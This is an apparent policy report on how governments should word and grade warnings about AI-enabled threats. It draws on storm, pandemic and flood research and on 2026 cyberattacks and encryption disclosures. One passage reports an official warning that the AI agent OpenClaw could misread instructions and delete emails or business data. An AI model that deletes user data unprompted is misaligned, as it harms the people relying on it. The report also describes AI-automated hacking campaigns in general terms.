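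The new format also has a separate line for the source of the information, such as radar or a trained spotter. Recipients can therefore see how bad the tornado may be and how good the evidence is, without working out both from one colour. The two aren't fully independent, because forecasters reserve "catastrophic" for confirmed tornadoes.

Adding a higher level to an alert scale can make the levels below it look less serious. A family that has heard of "catastrophic" tornado warnings may delay taking shelter when a warning doesn't carry that label, although an ordinary tornado can also kill people.

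### Whether extra levels change what people do

Experiments have produced different results. In *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place Decisions*, Casteel (2017) reports that impact-based warnings led more participants in his earlier work to choose to take shelter than standard warnings did. But participants made these choices in an experiment, where sheltering takes no time or effort.

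*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment, conducted during real weather, that randomly assigned participants to receive either standard warnings or warnings that also described the likely impacts. The impact-based warnings did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People were more likely to act when the event was closer, perhaps because they were more afraid. This suggests that urgency may affect behaviour more than a description of severity does. The experiment covered various kinds of threatening weather, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from impact-based warnings for tornadoes.

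Taylor and colleagues tested the British colours on 550 residents of London and Yorkshire in August 2019. About a third saw only the colour of a wind warning. The others saw a red warning and two amber ones, one for a likely storm with moderate impact and one for an unlikely storm with high impact. Some of them read a description of the likelihood and impact, and the rest saw the matrix as well.

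| Warning | Concern (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Intention to act (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Colour only** | | | |
| Yellow | 44 | 57 | 2.8 |
| Amber | 54 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Red | 71 | 72 | 3.7 |
| **With description** | | | |
| Amber, likely and moderate | 51 | 63 | 3.1 |
| Amber, unlikely but high-impact | 46 | 61 | 3.0 |
| Red | 71 | 73 | 3.7 |
| **With description and matrix** | | | |
| Amber, likely and moderate | 61 | 64 | 3.4 |
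| Amber, unlikely but high-impact | 54 | 61 | 3.2 |
| Red | 73 | 72 | 3.8 |

On average, people understood the order of the colours. But 26% of those who saw only colours were more concerned by yellow than by amber, and 12% were more concerned by yellow than by red. The 12% may reflect careless answers more than confusion. If so, perhaps half of the 26% really couldn't tell yellow from amber.

People worried less about the unlikely, high-impact storm than about the likely, moderate one. They even rated its impact as less severe, although they had been told the opposite. People seem to form one overall impression of a danger and base all their answers on it. The effect on what they intended to do was only 0.1 or 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the experiment did not measure behaviour. After a real windstorm in 2017, some of the same researchers had found no difference in reported action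 between people in yellow and amber areas.

Some AI-enabled threats, above all biological weapons, are unlikely but severe. If an agency tells recipients that such an attack is unlikely, some will probably do less than the possible harm justifies. Hiding the probability would be dishonest and would reduce trust when nothing happened. The agency can instead give the probability and ask for a specific measure that is easy enough to be worth taking even when an attack is unlikely.

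### WHO's pandemic phases

Public health has already had a dispute over what an alert level should measure. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza. The top phases depended on where the virus was spreading, and no phase depended on how ill it made people. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 required an outbreak in a country in another region.

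WHO declared phase 6, its highest pandemic phase, for a new H1N1 influenza virus on 11 June 2009. The declaration followed WHO's rules, because the virus had spread between continents. But many people took the highest phase to mean a catastrophe, while WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate and said most patients recovered quickly. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so the declaration committed them to large purchases however severe the pandemic was. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies.

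In 2011, an independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, a US public health scholar, reviewed WHO's response. It found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity and recommended simpler phases. WHO replaced the scale in 2013 and told countries to base their measures on their own assessments of risk.

WHO had a reason to measure spread, though. Laboratories can confirm within days that a virus has reached another country, but early estimates of severity are often wrong because hospitals see the sickest patients first. Severity was hard to judge even later. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 virus, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. WHO's triggers were easy to observe, which is useful in an alert scale. The mistake was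 letting governments tie expensive responses to a level that didn't measure whether they were needed.

The same confusion could arise with AI. A count of how many criminals use a hacking tool measures spread, and a test of what the tool can do measures capability. A hospital can't work out from either one how much harm to expect. For example, the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC announced in November 2026 would have justified a higher level on a scale of spread, but not necessarily on a scale of severity.

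### From one international emergency level to two

WHO's broader alert covers any disease or other health hazard. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. This is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. For years the alert had only two states, declared and not declared.

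The simplicity had a drawback. On 30 January 2020, WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, its highest alert. On 11 March it described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force in the regulations. Many governments took strong measures only after the second announcement, because they were waiting for a higher level that didn't formally exist.

Since 19 September 2025 it has existed. Amended regulations allow the director-general to declare a "pandemic emergency" when an international emergency involves a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

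- It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, which includes disruption to international traffic and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

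This level also combines several measures, but its definition lists each one, and the disease must meet them all. A mild virus that spread around the world, as one did in 2009, would probably not meet the second condition. The phrase "at high risk" allows WHO to act before hospitals fill up, but it also leaves more room for disagreement about when the risk is high.

The amendments don't bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025. The new level might also repeat the problem of early 2020 if governments take an ordinary international emergency to mean they can still wait. One remedy is to give each level its own consequences. Under the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, for example, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccine production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency.

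### China's coloured warnings and AI

China already has a general emergency system and has begun to extend it to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides officials' work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. The law rates danger separately, using warning colours that rise from blue to yellow, orange and red. The colour depends on how urgent the event is, how it is developing and how much harm it may do.

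A 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents uses the same colours for classes of incident, from ordinary (blue) to especially serious (red). Provinces and ministries can issue warnings up to orange, while a central office decides on red. Every warning must include the area at risk, the measures recipients should take and the deadline for taking them. These requirements are the most useful part of the plan, because a network operator who isn't sure what orange measures can still follow the instructions.

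*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials have applied this approach to AI. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September the standards committee TC260 issued a guide for companies that run generative AI services. The guide uses the law's four phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers problems such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

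Zhang and colleagues think the existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and don't adequately cover catastrophes. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to stronger safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold. Such thresholds would add a warning stage before any incident, which a scale of incident severity can't provide.

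A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI has "yellow lines", which call for more oversight when a model approaches them, and "red lines", which can stop its development or release. These colours measure what a model can do, whereas the colours in the cyber plan measure what an incident may do to a network. A model could therefore cross a red line in a laboratory while the cyber warning was blue. A journalist who reported a "red" AI alert could easily mislead both developers and network operators, though the two audiences may be different enough that the shared colours otherwise cause little trouble.

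Officials can also warn about AI without assigning an alert level. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the country's computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Officials specified the danger, who had to act and what they had to do, which probably mattered more than an alert level would have.

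### An illustrative scale for AI-enabled threats

The scale below was devised for this report. No government uses it, and nobody has tested it. Its levels measure only how soon recipients must act. The agency would state likelihood, severity and the strength of its evidence separately in each warning.

| Level | Observable trigger | Addressees | Action | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
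| 1. Prepare | A government test shows that a model may enable a kind of serious harm that earlier models could not | The developer and the organisations best placed to prevent the harm | Name a person in charge, check basic protection and rehearse a response | 90 days |
| 2. Protect | An equally capable model is available to people whom its developer can't cut off | Organisations with a weakness that the model could exploit | Fix the weakness or add a safeguard | 14 days |
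| 3. Respond | Investigators confirm repeated attacks or, where many lives are at risk, one serious attempt | Likely victims and anyone who may hold evidence | Search for signs of an attack, apply specific fixes and report findings | 72 hours |
| 4. Emergency | Officials confirm deaths, the release of a dangerous substance or the loss of an essential service | Everyone who can limit the harm, including the public if it can help | Follow emergency instructions, such as isolating systems | At once, with a first report within 24 hours |

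The 90-day deadline is based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, a firm that met the deadline would be ready at least a month before criminals could download a similar model. The shortest deadlines have precedents in rules for AI companies. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's law, in force from January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. But writing a report is easier than repairing a network, so an agency should check its deadlines with the people who would have to meet them.

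In the case of the 2026 cyberattacks, AISI's test of Mythos would have triggered level 1 in April. British ministers asked for similar preparations in their letter, but a level 1 warning on 15 April would also have set a deadline of 14 July. Level 2 would have followed when an open-weight model matched Mythos on the same test, or when investigators found criminals buying access to such a model through illegal resellers. With the usual lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between mid-August and mid-November. At level 2, the agency would have written to organisations with exposed systems and given them two weeks to fix those systems.

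The NCSC's announcement of 24 November and CISA's alert of 30 November would have met the trigger for level 3. Organisations that used the targeted software would have had 72 hours to search their records and install the fixes. The rise in attacks began in September, so level 3 could have come weeks earlier if victims and agencies had shared their findings sooner. The agency would move to level 4 only for a confirmed emergency, such as a regional power cut or a hospital network that could no longer treat patients.

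Suppose government testers can't rule out that a new AI model would help someone with basic training make a dangerous virus. This triggers a level 1 warning to the developer, companies that make DNA to order and public health laboratories. The developer strengthens its safeguards, and the DNA companies check how well they screen customers and orders. The agency gives the public no instructions because there is nothing useful for people to do.

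Some months later, a model with similar abilities becomes available to download. At level 2, the DNA companies have 14 days to begin screening every order, including short fragments that a buyer could join together. Then police find a person who has a plan for making the virus and has ordered some of the materials. One serious attempt is enough for level 3 because the possible loss is so large. Suppliers have 72 hours to look for related orders, and hospitals learn which symptoms to report. The agency shouldn't wait for proof that the suspect used AI, because the suppliers need to search their records either way. If the police had found the plan first, the agency would have gone straight to level 3. A confirmed release would trigger level 4, and the public would get instructions.

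Level 1 is the weakest part of the scale. Frontier models improve so quickly that some test result might justify level 1 every few months, which could amount to the permanent warning that Taggart and Wilke's rules are meant to prevent. The agency can limit this by tying each warning to one named ability and setting an expiry date. It could also raise the standard for a "serious" harm, but if it did so each time a new model met the standard, risk could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. When Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, METR's policy director warned that abandoning yes-or-no thresholds could have the same effect.

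## What the text of a warning should say

An alert level is only a word or a colour, so recipients must learn almost everything else from the accompanying text. Researchers who study storms, floods and chemical accidents largely agree on what that text should contain, and have tested parts of their advice in experiments.

### The five elements

Mileti and Sorensen recommend that every public warning cover five topics. The table applies these topics to a flood, mostly using Mileti and Sorensen's examples, and to an invented attack on payroll software.

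| Element | Flood | Payroll software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The mayor, after talking to the weather service and local scientists | The national cyber agency and the software's maker |
| Hazard and consequences | A wall of water 20 feet high, moving at 40 miles an hour | Intruders who can redirect salaries to their own accounts |
| Who is affected | Everyone between Second and Fifth Streets | Firms that run version 4 or older |
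| When | The water could arrive after 10 p.m. | Attacks began on Monday |
| What to do | By 9:45 p.m., be on ground higher than the top of City Hall | Install the update by Friday, or disconnect the software from the internet |

The detail matters because people interpret vague advice differently. Households may disagree about what counts as "high ground", so Mileti and Sorensen want officials to name a landmark. They also want officials to tell people outside the danger area that they are safe, and why, since those people will hear the warning too.

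An agency can give firm advice even when it is unsure about the hazard. In Mileti and Sorensen's example, officials admit they don't know whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper but tell everyone to leave. A cyber agency could admit it doesn't know which firms criminals will attack first and still tell every firm using the faulty software to update it today. If the advice later changes, the agency should state its earlier advice and explain what has changed.

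Mileti and Sorensen argue that warnings don't have to be short, contrary to common belief. People want a lot of information when they think they are in danger, even though they ignore long advertisements. If officials don't provide it, people ask neighbours and relatives, who may be wrong.

### How people process a warning

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) explains why missing information causes delay. In the model, people must first receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand its words. They then form beliefs about the threat, the actions they could take, and the people and organisations involved. They use these beliefs to decide what to do, but obstacles such as a lack of money or transport may still stop them.

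Someone who is uncertain at any stage tends to look for more information before moving on. A security manager who reads that "critical systems" are at risk may spend the morning finding out whether the company's systems are among them. In the worst case, people keep searching until it is too late to act. People may skip stages if they trust the source completely or have to obey it, but few agencies can rely on either.

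Two parts of the model are especially relevant to AI-enabled threats. Lindell and Perry point out that people can't see, hear or smell some hazards, such as radiation. A company usually can't see an intruder in its network either, so it depends more on the warning's text than a family that can watch a river rise does. They also argue that people's opinion of a protective action is a better predictor of whether they will take it than their opinion of the hazard. A director who is already worried about AI may still do nothing if the proposed fix looks useless or too expensive.

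Officials sometimes keep warnings vague because they fear causing panic. Lindell and Perry write that panic is rare, and that when people respond badly, it is more often because they lack information than because they think irrationally.

### Experiments on length and completeness

*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) studied the alerts that US authorities send to mobile phones, which were then limited to 90 characters. One experiment compared a standard alert with three improved versions of different lengths. The figures show the share of participants who scored above the median on each measure.

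| Message | Understood it, believed it and decided what to do | Felt that it applied to them | Would look for more information before acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message, with room for perhaps 230 words, did best on all three measures. It also contained more information, so the experiment doesn't show that length helps by itself. Participants reacted to a hypothetical danger, and people in a real emergency might read less carefully.

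Another experiment removed one element of the warning at a time. Without instructions, the share of participants who scored above the median on understanding what to do fell from 52% to 17%. Without a description of the hazard, the share who scored above the median on understanding the risk fell from 55% to 33%. Removing the source, the location or the time had no comparable effect. However, *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, later found that the effect of each omission differed between a wildfire and a chemical release. An agency therefore can't assume it is safe to leave out the elements that mattered least in one experiment.

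After the September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, Bean and colleagues surveyed residents who had received phone alerts. More than a quarter hadn't thought the message was meant for them, which is another sign that location matters. Residents also disagreed about what "proceed to higher ground" meant.

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested the Warning Lexicon, a set of standard phrases that helps officials write complete alerts. Each of 973 New Yorkers saw one of three kinds of message about one of five hazards, such as a blackout or a chemical release. People who read the Lexicon message understood it better, were more likely to believe it, and felt more able to protect themselves than people who read messages in the city's usual style, even when those messages were complete. But they were no more likely to feel personally at risk or to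 decide what to do.

*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) reports that the Lexicon also did better than the usual messages among 1,676 people in five other cities. Sutton helped create the Lexicon and runs a business that trains officials to write alerts, so a test by another team would be useful. Still, the finding that better wording didn't change people's decisions does not favor the Lexicon.

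Few phone alerts follow this advice. In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025) told Congress that only 8.5% of US phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 contained all five elements. Lack of space is part of the reason, but most alerts with room for 360 characters were also incomplete. According to figures from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, 21.1% of these alerts contained all five elements, compared with 2.9% of alerts limited to 90 characters.

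### Fear and effective action

Frightening messages have a fairly small effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, and found an average change of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would help.

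*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used a much stricter standard, including only experiments that varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the proposed action, and that measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a more threatening message changed behaviour only if people also had an effective way to respond. The two reviews disagree about whether fear can work without an effective action to take, but both support offering one. Much of this research concerns health, where people have weeks or years to change a habit, and it may not apply to a warning that requires action within hours. In the Boulder survey, residents who were more frightened were no quicker to avoid flooded areas.

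An agency issuing a cyber warning should describe a frightening attack only alongside a fix that the reader can carry out. If a firm can't get an update, telling it how to disconnect the system might help, but repeating how dangerous the attackers are won't.

### Probabilities

Agencies often leave out probabilities because they expect people to misunderstand them. Joslyn and LeClerc tested this in 2012 with an earlier version of the road-salting game. Some players saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, a later study that adapted the game, reports that players who saw the probability made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more.

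Joslyn and LeClerc also made the forecasts less accurate. Players who saw only temperatures became reluctant to pay for salt, but the effect was weaker among players who saw probabilities. A simple explanation is that a forecast of a freezing night looks wrong if the night is mild. If the agency instead gives a 70% chance of freezing, people should expect three such nights in ten to stay above freezing.

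People misread numerical probabilities, but they also misread words such as "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, researchers asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters to put numbers on common terms. Their answers ranged from 2% to 50% for "possible", from 8% to 64% for "likely", and from 28% to 90% for "very likely". One forecaster's "possible" could therefore mean a higher probability than another's "very likely". Forecasters and members of the public gave similar answers on average, but that doesn't help someone who has to interpret a single forecaster's warning.

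A more serious objection is that probabilities may help only people who are good with numbers. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation by Grounds, examined this. Grounds and Joslyn reported in 2018 that, in related experiments, everyone except people with extremely poor numerical skills made better decisions with probabilities, and no group did worse.

But the game was easier than most decisions about AI-enabled threats, because players got reasonably reliable probabilities. A cyber agency may have only a wide range based on guesses, in which case it should publish the range and explain the guesses. It must also specify what the probability refers to. "A 5% chance of attack" could mean that each firm has a 5% chance of being a victim, or that there is a 5% chance of at least one attack. A longer statement is much harder to misread: "We expect criminals to attack between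 2 and 10 of every 100 firms that use this software this month."

### Three warnings compared

Governments issued three different kinds of text about AI and hacking in 2026. On 15 April, the same day as the British ministers' letter, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published technical advice for organisations in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint appeal to leaders. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described attacks under way. It updated the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a more technical alert of 13 November about one hacking tool.

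| Element | Singapore, April | Five Eyes, June | FBI, November and December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | One agency, which relied on reports of what the models could do | Six agency heads, who cited no specific evidence | The FBI, which cited its investigations, reports from victims and outside research |
| Hazard and consequences | AI could cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours. Little on what a victim would suffer | Faster, larger and more sophisticated attacks that could cause operational and financial crises | Automated break-ins and data theft, with real cases in the November alert |
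| Who is affected | Organisations in general, especially those with systems exposed to the internet | Businesses of every size and governments | Organisations with exposed systems such as customer portals, cloud services and links to suppliers |
| When | No sign of misuse yet, and no forecast of when it might begin | "The timeline is not years, it is months" | Under way since at least August for one tool, and October for the wider campaigns |
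| What to do | Six immediate measures and twelve longer-term ones | Four requests to leaders and five broad practical steps | Search for listed signs of intrusion, automate the first response and tighten access |

Singapore's advisory is strongest on what to do. The agency separated urgent measures from slower ones, told organisations to start by fixing serious flaws in internet-facing systems, and offered alternatives. For example, an organisation that can't add a second login step to a system should let only approved network addresses connect to it. The agency also sensibly admitted, openly, that there was no sign of misuse. This made the advisory less dramatic, but it meant that a summer without attacks would not prove the agency wrong.

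The Five Eyes statement has the most impressive source. Mileti and Sorensen found that people believe warnings most when several different kinds of people issue them. Six agency heads from five countries come fairly close to that, although they all work in cybersecurity. CyberScoop noted, though, that they cited no specific sources or methods for their conclusion, and that their advice was largely the same as it had been for decades. Old advice can still be right, since the attackers CISA described in November were exploiting familiar weaknesses. But readers who have heard it many times need to know what has changed, and they need a date rather than "act quickly."

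The sentence about months is also ambiguous. It follows a prediction that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available to the public within the year. A company director might reasonably take it to mean that their own company would be attacked within months. The agencies could have avoided the confusion by naming the event they expected.

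The FBI's texts are the most specific. In its November alert, the FBI reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, and that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In its December notice, it gives security teams network addresses and patterns of activity to look for. To avoid false alarms, it also advises them to check an address before blocking it, because cloud providers may since have given it to an innocent customer.

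However, the two texts are harder to use together. The November alert dates attacks with the ARTEX tool from at least August, while the December notice dates the wider AI-enabled campaigns from at least October. Both can be true because of the words "at least", but a security team that relied on the December notice might search two months too few of its records. A sentence about customers of a backup service also differs between copies. The FBI's document refers to an attack that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, whereas a copy in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to "attempted sign-ins". One wording presumably corrects the other. An attempted sign-in is much less serious than a successful one, so the FBI should have marked the change clearly.

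The FBI published the December notice as a "public service announcement", but much of it is intelligible only to specialists. They need the technical detail, and a small firm's director needs a plain introduction to pass on to them. An illustrative opening, with deadlines that the FBI did not set, might read:

> The FBI is investigating criminals who use automated tools to break into organisations through customer portals, supplier links and cloud accounts. Some have gained high-level access in under three hours. We don't know who they will attack next. If you use any of these systems, ask your security team or IT supplier today to look for the signs listed below. Within 72 hours, make sure they can cut off a stolen account automatically.

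This covers all five elements in about 75 words. It could also include a probability if the FBI had one. None of the three real warnings gave a numerical probability or set a deadline for any of the measures.

### The case for broad statements

It may be unfair to judge the Five Eyes statement by rules for flood warnings. The agency heads addressed leaders, not technicians, and asked them to give their security staff "authority and resources". Most security managers already know that they should replace old systems, but they often lack the money. Unlike a list of network addresses, a statement signed by the heads of six agencies could help them get it from a sceptical board.

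Broad statements can also come earlier. Replacing a hospital's old computers may take a year, so the board has to approve the spending long before anyone can identify a particular attacker. If the agencies had waited until they could be as specific as the FBI's December notice, it would have been too late for that kind of preparation.

This is a good reason to write separately for boards, but it doesn't justify leaving out the elements. Boards act by making decisions, and an agency can say precisely what decision it wants. It could ask directors to list all systems that no longer get security updates, and to approve a plan and budget for replacing them by the end of September. In April, Kendall and Jarvis asked a similarly broad audience for specific things, such as certification under a named scheme. The Five Eyes agencies asked leaders to "stay actively engaged", but a board can't tell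 when it has finished doing that.

No one knows whether either approach changed budgets. An agency could find out cheaply by randomly assigning companies to receive either a general appeal or a specific request, then asking them six months later what spending their boards had approved.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Plain wording is harder for US agencies because, on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered them to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their public communications. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes ordinary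 software.

"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. A reader who knows that meaning could conclude from the title of the FBI's December notice that criminals control one. The November alert describes a more ordinary tool, ARTEX, which has no AI model of its own and connects to models from other developers. Attackers mostly chose cheap versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The threat was serious because the tool was fast, cheap and easy to use, and readers can't learn that from the word "super".

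The White House argues for the change on the grounds that "artificial intelligence" understates what today's best systems can do. That may be true of the best systems, but a warning needs a term that distinguishes them from the rest. If an agency calls every AI system "Super Intelligence", it will have trouble naming one that surpasses people, just as an agency that always issues red alerts cannot signal a more serious threat.

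Readers may also fail to recognise the abbreviation SI. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, had to explain that it is the label US agencies now use for AI. Giella found both terms on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A company in California could therefore get two warnings about the same attack that use different names for the technology, and a search of its inbox for "AI" might find only one.

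The confusion may not last. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and people can get used to an odd name. In the meantime, federal officials can often avoid the label by describing what the technology does, for example "automated hacking tools". CISA kept "Super Intelligence" out of the title of its November alert but used "agentic offensive frameworks" instead, which probably means even less to the director of a small firm.

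## When agencies, companies and experts say different things

People rarely act on one warning alone, however well written. For *Social Processes in Disaster*, Drabek (1969) interviewed 278 families who had faced a flood in Denver in 1965. Some telephoned the police or relatives to check the warning, and others went to look for themselves. Mileti and Sorensen regard such checking as normal, so an agency should assume that recipients will compare its warning with whatever else they can find. If the sources disagree, recipients must decide whom to believe before deciding what to do.

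### Studies of conflicting messages

Conflicting messages can make people do more than officials want. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the plant's owner, state officials and federal regulators gave different accounts of the danger. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. This advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Flynn's *Three Mile Island Telephone Survey* (1979), which covered about 1,500 households, asked evacuees why they had left. 91% said the situation had seemed dangerous, and 83% cited confusing information. Evacuees were recalling their reasons months later, but the size of the evacuation suggests that many of them took confusion as a sign of danger.

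*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants read snow forecasts from several sources and decided whether to close schools. Inaccurate forecasts significantly reduced trust, but disagreement between forecasts did not. Participants seemed to combine the forecasts into their own estimate, and they made more cautious decisions when the forecasts disagreed.

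Research on health advice is less encouraging. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 2,700 US adults to see news stories and social media posts with or without conflicting health advice. Those who saw the conflicting advice were later less receptive to campaigns on other health topics, where experts agree. Weather forecasters can disagree without people thinking worse of forecasting, perhaps because people know that snow is hard to predict and find out the next day who was right. Readers of health advice may never find out, and the same may be true of companies that read warnings about encryption.

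### The encryption warnings, day by day

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum migration means replacing that encryption, in every website, device and program that uses it, with methods that such a computer should not be able to break.

The public warnings came after months of private ones. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The government asked the companies to pause the work. On 16 November Anthropic shared different results, about lattice cryptography, with several outside cryptographers. The main post-quantum standards rely on hard problems about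 lattices, which are regular grids of points.

Rumours reached the public before any official statement. On 26 November *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough, and on 28 November *The Guardian* described talk of major findings at AI companies. One rumour was that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would defeat RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The same weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer, pointed people to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed 21 members and a "forthcoming statement". Weis worked at Anthropic and had to add that the panel was independent of the company and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

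On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its lattice results and the panel published its assessment. The attack didn't threaten any encryption in practical use. For two days, the rumours seemed to have been about a mainly theoretical result.

On Wednesday 2 December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their migration in its own press release. Eight technology companies supported the government's guidance and urged organisations in general to migrate as soon as possible. Paoletto lists them as Amazon, Anthropic,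 Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was more alarming. He wrote on X that his company had been briefed, told readers "Do not ignore this" and advised them to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, were affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines instead. Those guidelines allow RSA with long keys as a stopgap, so anyone who had acted on his first advice might have started replacing the wrong systems.

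NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, published its statement at about 5:30 pm on 3 December. NIST (2026) was still confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. Soghoian noticed that the agency had not linked to the statement from its home page or news pages.

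Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) supplied some of the missing context in a joint statement. They said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies also brought forward their own migration, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

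### Two sets of results

Many readers confused Anthropic's lattice results, which concern the new encryption methods that organisations are moving to, with the undisclosed discoveries, which concern the methods they already use. A reader who made this mistake could easily conclude that the government was telling everyone to adopt the encryption that Anthropic had just attacked.

Outsiders can check the lattice results. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more work than attacks already known. It would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The attack matters in the long term because, if designers enlarged the systems in a certain way, their security would grow much more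 slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but still advises organisations to migrate from today's methods, which a quantum computer could break with far less effort.

Outsiders can only infer what the undisclosed discoveries are. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, points out that the NSA's technical guidance told operators to look for most elliptic curves but not for RSA. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also notes that the NSA now accepts a widely available combination of old and new encryption that it used to discourage, which suggests it is in a hurry.

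Valsorda's inference is plausible but not conclusive. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA never described the listed methods as weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems in the first place. The list could therefore partly reflect old policy. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier, another security expert, heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, had been broken.

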